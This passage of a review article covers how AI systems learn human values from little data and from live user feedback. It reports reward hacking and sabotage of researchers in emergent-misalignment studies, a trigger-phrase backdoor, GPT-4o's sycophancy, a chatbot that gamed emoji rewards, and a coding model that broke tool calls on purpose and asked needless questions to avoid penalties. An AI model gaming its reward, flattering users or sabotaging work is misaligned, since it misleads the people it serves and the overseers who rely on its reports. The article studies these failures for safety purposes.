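Wojtowicz and colleagues tested both ideas with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only made choices. A second group also saw three inferences after each choice, for example that they liked emotional films, and could confirm or remove each one. A third group could change each inference on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The table shows how many percentage points each step added when predicting choices that the system had not learned from.

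| Change | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named features instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding the option to confirm or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding the option to change inferences on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Ten random directions are an easy baseline to beat, since they discard most of the text encoder's information about the options. Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared the named features with a stronger baseline, the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The named features predicted choices better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. For films, then, naming the features made the system easier to understand but no more accurate.

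Corrections added less, and their standardized effect sizes were all below 0.5, which usually counts as medium. Confirming or removing inferences had an effect of 0.39 on dilemmas and −0.08 on films, while changing them on a scale had an effect of 0.17 on dilemmas and 0.24 on films.

After only a few choices, the system predicted people's choices substantially better if it also had their corrections, but this advantage faded as it received more choices. Corrections therefore mainly shorten the error-prone period, which is the safety reason for wanting a system to learn quickly.

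How much the system should trust the corrections is a separate problem. It adds a penalty to its calculation,

penalty = (μ/2) · ‖θ − θ̄‖²

where θ stands for the ten weights it is learning, θ̄ for the weights that the person's corrections suggest, and μ for how far it trusts the corrections. In the live experiment μ was 2. A later analysis of the dilemmas found that values between 0.01 and 1 predicted choices better, so the live system had trusted people's words too much compared with their choices. The table uses settings that the researchers selected afterwards, and a system for a new kind of choice would need its own pilot study to find them.

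People's approval was a poor guide to accuracy. When film viewers could confirm or remove a system's inferences, the system became no better at predicting their choices. Yet they rated its predictions as more accurate, and they preferred its new description of their tastes to the old one by about one point on a six-point scale. Someone who checks what an assistant has inferred about them could approve of a convincing description that doesn't improve its behaviour.

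The ten features also account for only about 15% of the variation between options. If a person cares about something the features don't capture, the system can't learn it or include it in the list of inferences for the person to correct. Both experiments measured only accuracy and approval, and wrong predictions harmed no one. The results therefore don't show whether a gain of eight percentage points would prevent harmful actions or only minor mistakes, such as recommending a dull film.

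### Asking about what the teacher neglected

People also leave things out when they demonstrate. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but not think about how close it comes to another person. The robot could then conclude that people don't mind having hot coffee near them.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from an earlier method that detects neglected features by how much they vary between demonstrations. A language model also picks out features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then builds a prior by keeping what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, resetting to complete uncertainty about the neglected ones, and assuming that the irrelevant ones have almost no effect on the reward.

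Next, the robot shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, choosing the pairs whose answers it expects to be most informative. Since most of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, these pairs differ mainly in how close the cup comes to the person. Without the new prior, it would use its first few questions to unlearn false conclusions from the demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes, one with a cup of coffee and one with a kitchen utensil near a stove. They measured the true reward of the movements the robot rated highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new prior improved this reward over standard methods by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person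 and whether the utensil pointed at them.

The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on that when answering. This is meant to prevent the careless answers that make learning from comparisons so slow. As in Xing's model, a factor β represents how much attention the person pays, but here each feature has its own β. These are all equal unless the robot gives an explanation, in which case it assumes that β is zero for every feature it didn't mention.

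Twelve people tried both the prior and the explanations in the coffee scene, answering ten questions per task. The prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Partial eta squared, which compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left over, was 0.92 for the prior, 0.87 for the explanations and 0.58 for the extra benefit of combining them. Values above 0.14 usually count as large, but values tend to be higher when every participant tries every version, as here, because differences between people aren't counted in the leftover variation.

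The conditions were also favourable. The researchers told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected, so it never asked about the wrong ones. They also told participants which preferences to teach the robot, and judged the result against those preferences instead of the participants' own values. In the simulations, the robot had to identify neglected features itself, and it sometimes mistook a well-demonstrated feature for a neglected one. It then discarded what it had learned about that feature and behaved worse until it had received enough answers to relearn it.

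Explanations made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. But participants didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they showed no clear preference for getting explanations. One participant wasn't sure "how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors". The simulations showed the same problem. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped with the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. If people judge movements only by the distance to a person, the robot never learns how to balance that distance against keeping the cup away from the laptop.

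Comparisons also took less physical effort than demonstrations. Participants rated it at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who had guided a robot arm by hand in an earlier experiment. Overall workload was lower too, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Merker and colleagues measured the quality of the learned reward, not the harm done while learning it. Participants judged simulated movements, so a bad movement couldn't burn anyone, however many questions the robot asked. Learning from fewer answers would prevent harm only if a robot started work after a fixed number of answers, because it would then start with a better estimate of the reward. The researchers chose simulation because a real arm can't safely perform arbitrary movements. If they had filtered out the unsafe movements instead, people would have seen only acceptable behaviour, and reward models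 fitted to such data overrate behaviour that people reject.

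## Experiments with language models that learn values from little data

A language model learns a lot about what people like and object to from text written by many people, before it interacts with any one user. This could reduce mistakes by lowering the starting error rate or by making the rate fall faster with each piece of feedback. To distinguish these effects, an experiment needs people whose wishes the model can't guess in advance. Wynn and colleagues' test of nine chat models didn't include such people.

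### Starting well but learning slowly

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models act as booking assistants for simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights, then found out which one the user wanted. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the 624 possible users had a fixed weight for each feature. After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without giving feedback.

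They compared the models with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. It starts with all 624 reward functions equally likely, discards those that the user's choice contradicts, and recommends the flight that scores best under the average of the rest. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains that a Bayes-optimal learner is by definition the one with the lowest average cumulative regret, so no learner can adapt faster on average. The table shows how often each assistant picked the right flight. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

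| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

The program's error rate fell from 42% to 19%, while GPT-4.1 Mini's fell only from 60% to 58%. Asking the models to reason step by step, replacing the descriptions with numbers, or extending the conversation to 30 rounds didn't help much. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may update better.

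Prior knowledge didn't help in this test, because for every simulated user who liked cheap flights, another liked expensive ones. Qiu and colleagues therefore also recruited 500 people to act as users. With them, the same kind of off-the-shelf model did well after a single round, but still didn't improve in later rounds. The researchers think the models were guessing what most travellers want. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (Van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) gives the example of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

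In this task, training on text lowered the starting error rate but did little to speed up learning. People with common preferences benefit from the first day, but someone who wants a long stopover to rest between flights may have to keep correcting the same mistake. Averaging test results over users could easily hide this problem.

### Teaching a model to update

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models to learn faster, using 6,240 example conversations of five rounds each. In one version of the examples, the assistant was an oracle that always recommended the right flight, and in the other it was the Bayesian program, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows each model's accuracy after one round and after five.

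| Model | No extra training | Trained on the oracle | Trained on the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Models trained on the Bayesian program's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, did better than models trained on the oracle's answers, which are always right. In the first round, the conversation contains no evidence to explain the oracle's choice of flight. The Bayesian program's guesses always follow from the evidence so far, so a model can learn from them how to use that evidence. The skill also carried over to tasks that weren't in the training data. After five rounds of recommending hotels, Gemma's accuracy was 37% without extra training, 53% after training on the oracle's answers and 66% after training on the Bayesian program's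 guesses. On real products from a shopping site, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%.

With human users, the language models trained on the Bayesian program did better than the program itself. People's choices in the experiment often conflicted with their stated preferences, and the models handled these conflicts better than the program, which, like the ellipsoid learner, can't undo the effect of a careless choice.

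A model may also have better information about a user than its recommendations suggest. Qiu and colleagues asked each model to describe the user's preferences, for example on a scale from 1 to 5 for price, and calculated the best flight from the answers. After five rounds, these calculated choices were more accurate than the models' own recommendations, at 48% versus 37% for the untrained Gemma and 57% versus 51% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The untrained models' recommendations matched the calculated ones only 21% to 53% of the time, so asking an assistant what it has learned about someone is not a reliable test of how it will act.

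Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, looked inside Gemma to find out why it made better recommendations when trained on the Bayesian program than when trained on the oracle. They trained simple probes to read estimates of the user's preferences from the model's internal activations. The Bayesian-trained version's estimates were closer to the Bayesian program's. The oracle-trained version also used its estimates less well. When the researchers copied the better estimates into it, its recommendations improved but were still worse than the other version's.

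The two versions also made different kinds of error, which a count of mistakes would not show. When the model trained on the Bayesian program was wrong, it gave on average 52% of its probability to the program's second choice and 17% to its last choice. The figures for the oracle version were 48% and 26%.

Both trained versions gave about the same results when the researchers shuffled the earlier rounds, as a Bayesian learner should if the user's preferences are fixed. Language models often fail this test; *Everything Is Prediction* reports that the order of the examples in a prompt changes their predictions. An assistant with this weakness could treat two people with identical wishes differently because one of them complained about the price first.

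### Fitting a few weights for each person

Another approach leaves the language model's ability to update alone and makes the problem smaller. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's tastes in answers are different mixtures of the same few ingredients. Their method, PReF, writes person i's reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

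r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 · φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ · φ_J(x, y)

The functions φ are *base reward functions*, which are the same for everybody and might measure how concise or how formal an answer is. Each person has their own weights λ. Suppose someone's weights are 2 for conciseness and −0.5 for formality. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B on both, its reward is 1.5 higher, and by the Bradley–Terry formula the person picks A about 82% of the time.

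The method has two stages:

1. Many users compare the same pairs of answers. From the pattern of agreement and disagreement, the system learns the base functions and each user's weights together.
2. For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and the system only has to estimate the weights. It shows the pair of answers whose predicted reward difference is most uncertain, updates the weights, and repeats.

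The first stage needs a lot of data, but none of it has to come from the new user. In tests with simulated users, a separate reward model for each person needed about 25 times as many answers from that person to do equally well. Fifteen carefully chosen pairs were as useful as more than 40 random ones. When each user gave 40 answers, using more than about six base functions helped little.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The system learned from each volunteer's first 15 choices. In the other 15, the choice was between an answer by GPT-4o and a version of that answer adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers didn't know about the switch. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

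This is a real gain from very little feedback, especially since the base functions came entirely from language models simulating users. But the volunteers still preferred the standard answer a third of the time. It is also unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from fitting the individual, because volunteers would also prefer a change that most people like. Giving some volunteers answers adapted to somebody else would test this. The system had also learned about matters such as length and tone, where a wrong guess is merely annoying.

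### How many people the features need

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose nearly the same design and prove how its accuracy depends on the people who supply the training data. Suppose m people each judge n pairs. W is the average variance of the model's loss within one person's judgments, and B is the variance of the average loss between people. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a given model's loss on this data and its loss on the whole population is at most about

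√(2 · ln(2/δ) · (W/n + B) / m)

once m is large. More judgments per person shrink only the W term, so even an unlimited number from the same 100 people leaves an error that only new people can reduce. If W and B are equal, 100 people who judge 100 pairs each give a bound about seven times as high as 10,000 people who judge one pair each, although the total number of judgments is the same.

The bound suggests that getting more work out of existing raters, though easier for most companies, is a poor way to prepare for unfamiliar users. It also limits methods like the one in *Limited Preference Data?* (2025), where Tao, Du and Li start from 1,000 human comparisons and create more by slightly altering the numbers that represent each answer inside a language model. They prove that the altered pairs roughly keep their order, and the reward model trained on them did better than one trained on comparisons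 written and labelled by other language models. But the new pairs are variations on what the original people said, so they can't reveal an objection that none of those people had.

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on invented users who liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in a prompt.

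These invented users are a hard case for a language model, because ordinary text contains almost no evidence that a person who dislikes adverbs will like long answers. The model's general knowledge would help more with real people. Still, as in the flight experiment, the models adapted poorly once their first guesses were useless.

The test also shows that the advantage of the shared features comes from training data that records who made each choice. The researchers took a standard reward model, trained without this record, and refitted only its last layer for each new user. This worked no better than not adapting the model at all. Without the record, a model can't learn which differences between people matter.

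Such a system can learn quickly because it considers only a few kinds of difference. For the same reason, it can't learn an objection to something that none of its base functions measure.

### Reward models that read examples

A developer may want to change what a reward model rewards without retraining it. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a reward model that takes example comparisons as part of its input and judges new answers by the standard those comparisons show. For each answer, the model outputs a score and a number that indicates how much evidence it has for that score.

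Training penalizes confidence that the number of examples doesn't justify. With N examples and the setting that the researchers chose, the best probability to give the preferred answer in a training comparison is

(1 + 10N) / (2 + 10N)

which is about 92% for one example and 98.8% for eight. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no such limit and can push the probability towards 100% after any amount of data.

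On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, the adaptable model's average accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A conventional, fixed reward model scored 70.2% with no examples. The adaptable model therefore needed dozens of examples to match the fixed one on ordinary preferences, and its advantage is in judging answers by standards that the fixed one never learned.

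With a single example, the results also depended heavily on which example was used. On the safety questions, accuracy averaged 85.6%, with a standard deviation of 15.4 points between runs. A second example reduced the deviation to 0.9 points. An average learning curve can hide the fact that the system learns almost nothing from some users' first example.

Hong and colleagues also reversed the examples so that they favoured the more harmful or dishonest answer. Given enough of these, the model preferred such answers in up to 89% of new pairs. The researchers present this as evidence that the model can follow any standard. This is also a safety risk, because a model that can learn good values from 64 examples can learn bad ones from the same number, depending on who supplies the examples.

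When only some of the examples were reversed, the model followed the reversed preference on some new pairs and the original preference on others. Hong and colleagues consider it ideal for the model to match the proportion in the examples, so if 30% are reversed, it should follow the reversed preference on 30% of new pairs. With 64 examples, it came within about eight percentage points of this target on average. Matching the proportion is useful if the examples come from a divided community. But if 30% of the examples are careless errors, the model should side with the majority every time rather than reproduce the errors.

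### Asking in words

These systems all learn from choices, but the flight task comes from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), where the assistant inferred a traveller's preferences from what they said when asking for a flight. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had a model interview people about what they wanted, using open questions or invented borderline cases. The topics included moral questions and which articles to recommend. The answers often predicted people's later judgments better than instructions they wrote unprompted or examples they labelled. People also said the interview took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

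That last finding addresses a weakness of written instructions, since people leave out whatever doesn't occur to them. An open question is useful because the person answering it can mention something the system had no feature for.

Later methods try to estimate whether a question is worth interrupting the user. In the flight task of *Value of Information* (2026), a language model estimates a probability for each of the user's possible preferences, then writes one multiple-choice question about a single preference that would help it choose between the available flights. Suppose the assistant has a 60% chance of picking the right flight now and would have a 90% chance after asking. Asking would then reduce the chance of a wrong booking by 30 percentage points. If a wrong booking is as bad as answering ten questions, that reduction is worth answering three, so the assistant should ask its one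 question.

The calculation is reliable only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model wrongly believes it already has a 95% chance of being right, the expected benefit of a question will seem at most half the burden of asking it, and the model will book without asking. Since off-the-shelf models updated so poorly in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, it seems risky to let them judge when they know enough.

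### Principles or examples

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared learning from people's choices with following instructions people wrote in advance. The instructions came from a dataset in which participants described how a language model should answer them. Answers that followed these instructions beat standard answers 61.9% of the time, while PReF's answers did so 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. A language model stood in for the participants when making and judging most of these choices, so the gap may be different for real people. The gap may also reflect PReF's base functions, which bring in knowledge from many other users that a written instruction lacks.

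In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgments of which answers were harmful with a short list of written principles. A language model compared pairs of answers using these principles, and its choices became the training data. This greatly reduces the feedback needed from people, but training still uses many comparisons.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then tested whether the list could be cut to a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalized from it to matters it didn't mention, such as not expressing a desire for power. More detailed lists still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and mostly measured what they said in conversation.

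A general principle works only if the model already has a good idea of what the principle covers. Much the same is true of examples, where the consequences of bad generalization are better documented.

### Learning the wrong lesson from a few thousand examples

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or offering dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

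The controls show that the effect depended on the apparent reason for writing the insecure code. Training on 6,000 examples of secure code didn't have this effect, so fine-tuning on code wasn't the cause. In another version, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. That model also gave almost no misaligned answers.

As with the candy robot's single penalty, the prior determines how broadly the model generalizes. The 6,000 secretly flawed programs are consistent with both an assistant that writes bad code and an assistant that doesn't care whether it harms people. The broader explanation is plausible because, in the text that language models learn from, people who hide security flaws in other people's software usually mean harm. The same kind of knowledge lets a model infer a whole set of values from a few examples, whether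 those values are good or bad.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect without code, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

Broad misbehavior can also arise without anyone choosing bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real ones. The model learned to cheat, and also became willing to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage the researchers' work. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it continued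 to misbehave in tasks where it acted on its own.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. As with the class on computer security, a stated reason changed how the model interpreted the examples. This is probably the best argument for combining principles with examples, since the model learns what to do from the examples while the principle limits how it generalizes from them.

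Fast learning can also help repair a misaligned model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a model that had become misaligned in this way. But somebody has to notice the problem first. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, it almost never gave a misaligned answer, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have had no reason to repair it.

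## Deployed systems that kept learning from their users

Few public cases show what happens when a product learns from its users. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, explain that developers usually train a system, freeze it before release and retrain it only when its performance has dropped. Two coding models from the company Cursor come closest to continuous learning, with updates every few hours. ChatGPT and Meta's chatbots have received new versions every few weeks or months, some trained partly on users' reactions.

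Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies themselves. Microsoft and OpenAI published explanations after public failures, while Cursor and Meta mainly reported improvements. The cases therefore can't show how often learning from users goes wrong.

### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported. Within 24 hours, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

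Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames Tay's offensive messages on a coordinated attack by some users. The company had used filters, user studies and stress tests, but they had not prepared it for this attack. The post gives no figure for how many people saw the messages.

It is unclear how much of this behaviour Tay had learned. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay began by parroting users and only later produced offensive messages of its own. A chatbot can repeat an insult without learning anything. Tay is therefore weak evidence about learning speed, but it does show that the people teaching a public system may not be honest, as most of the proofs assume they are.

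### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also fuelled anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged people to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reported no test that changed only the ratings signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

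In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. People usually rate an answer before they know how the advice will turn out. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may give an enthusiastic "yes" a thumbs-up and a month later regret quitting. More ratings of this kind would not have corrected the model, and a model that learned from them faster would probably have become sycophantic sooner. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any training on thumbs-up data risky.

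OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its automated behaviour tests generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different groups of users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault in those ratings. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

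The release began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for up to five days, the first three without any correction.

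ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the update could have reached at most that many people in a week. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people received a harmful answer. If one in 10,000 weekly users did, that would be 50,000 people.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Meta tested the effect of training on approval more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would get a heart emoji from users. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had. All three also received rewards for helpfulness and safety.

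Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table gives the results per million answers, along with the change in a helpfulness score from before the live test.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 7,200 | baseline |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 20,000 | 4% lower |
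| 0.3 | 1,280 | 28,000 | 16% lower |

With the highest weight, the chatbot received 280 more hearts per million answers and said "bye" in about 21,000 more answers per million. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every answer to a user who was still chatting. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

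The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But hearts are a poor measure of what people want from a whole conversation. They also discourage safe behaviour, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

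This test had a control group, so it shows that the added reward caused the extra goodbyes. OpenAI published nothing comparable about GPT-4o. But Han and colleagues still measured mainly approval with live users, and the helpfulness scores came from another reward model, so the test can't show whether people were better or worse off.

Another team at Meta repeatedly updated the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. The training relied mostly on comparisons by paid annotators. The team also selected some training examples by predicting whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

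Each version went through a seven-day A/B test, typically with about 10% of traffic in each group. Seven of the eight increased engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. The exception, version 12, reduced engagement per active user by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time in users' conversations, but only 43.7% in conversations from internal testing. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, a danger that the proofs about learned rewards had also shown. They now treat it as a warning sign if the reward model scores a new version's answers higher more than 65% of the time.

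Meta noticed the fault in version 12 because engagement fell. Engagement might not have fallen with a sycophantic version, since people may chat more with a character that always agrees with them.

### Coding models that learn within hours

Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next change. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the model learns from the suggestions that people accept or reject. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the person accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

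0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The rewards imply that one useful suggestion makes up for three unwanted ones. That may be reasonable for a line of code that a person can ignore, but not for an action that could delete their files.

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated Tab model and collect the data for the next update. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accepted a 28% higher share of them. For the same amount of use, people therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

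*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes using a similar method for Composer, which carries out larger programming tasks. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for serious faults. In an A/B test, the number of edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These measures are more informative than a thumbs-up, because people have had time to remove an edit that doesn't work. But an edit with a hidden security flaw can also stay in the code for years.

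Jackson and colleagues also disclosed two ways in which Composer had exploited its reward. One involved the tools it uses to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so these failures never counted against it. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting broken calls as failures.

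In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, this would have sharply reduced how often it edited anything. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

In the proofs, a learner can avoid mistakes by asking when it is unsure. Composer's behaviour shows that training on user feedback can also teach a system to ask unnecessary questions. The two kinds of question may look the same from the outside, but a cautious assistant should ask less often as it learns, and Composer was asking more often.

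Training on artificial tasks can also lead to such exploits. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it said that this kind of training had made the model more prone to exploiting its reward, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with in live use, because people who need to finish their work will complain. This is plausible for programming, where people often find out quickly whether the code runs, but less so for personal advice, since people who like being flattered have no reason to complain.

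### How exposure multiplies mistakes

One model can serve millions of people at once, so it may repeat a mistake many times before anyone corrects it. The expected number of mistakes before a repair is

requests per hour × error rate × hours until the repair

Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million in each update cycle. If one request in 10,000 led to a harmful suggestion, the model would make 2,500 to 3,300 of them before the next update.

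Mistake bounds usually assume that the learner updates after every mistake. If the halving learner whose bound is ten mistakes updates only once every two hours, at most ten of the two-hour periods can contain mistakes, but each of those periods can contain thousands.

Needing less feedback still helps if it allows more frequent updates. Composer needs large batches of data because its feedback is noisy, so a better learner could use smaller batches and update sooner. But faster learning saves little time once testing and release take up most of the update cycle.

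OpenAI took about three days to recognize the problem with GPT-4o and respond. It first gave the model an instruction in ordinary language, then restored an old version. Neither repair required the model to learn from more ratings. Keeping the old version ready mattered more than learning speed, although restoring it couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

Releasing an update to fewer people also limits the harm. If OpenAI had limited the April update to 1% of its users that weekend, the update could have reached at most about 5 million people. But the earlier A/B test was also small and didn't reveal the problem. With fewer users, complaints might also have taken longer to accumulate.

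A shared model can apply what it learns from one person's complaint to all users, but a few malicious users can also teach it something that harms everyone.

Frequent updates bring both mistakes and repairs to users sooner. Composer gets a new version every five hours, so a bad habit it learns can reach users the same day. Cursor can also release a repair the same day, but only after someone has noticed the habit and worked out which part of the reward caused it.

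Some developers therefore prefer to test a model thoroughly and then freeze it. Behdin and colleagues reply that the world and people's goals keep changing, so a frozen system can become unsafe too. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version that can take over if the system misbehaves. They also describe a system at the ride-hailing company Lyft that matches drivers with passengers and keeps learning from the results. Before using it worldwide, Lyft tested it by repeatedly switching between it and the old system and measuring the difference.

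Freezing the model would not have prevented the GPT-4o failure, because OpenAI had finished training and testing that version before release. But the only warning before the release came from experts who had spent a long time talking to the model. A company that releases a new version every five hours has little time for such conversations, so it depends even more on automated tests and user reactions, neither of which revealed the problem with GPT-4o.
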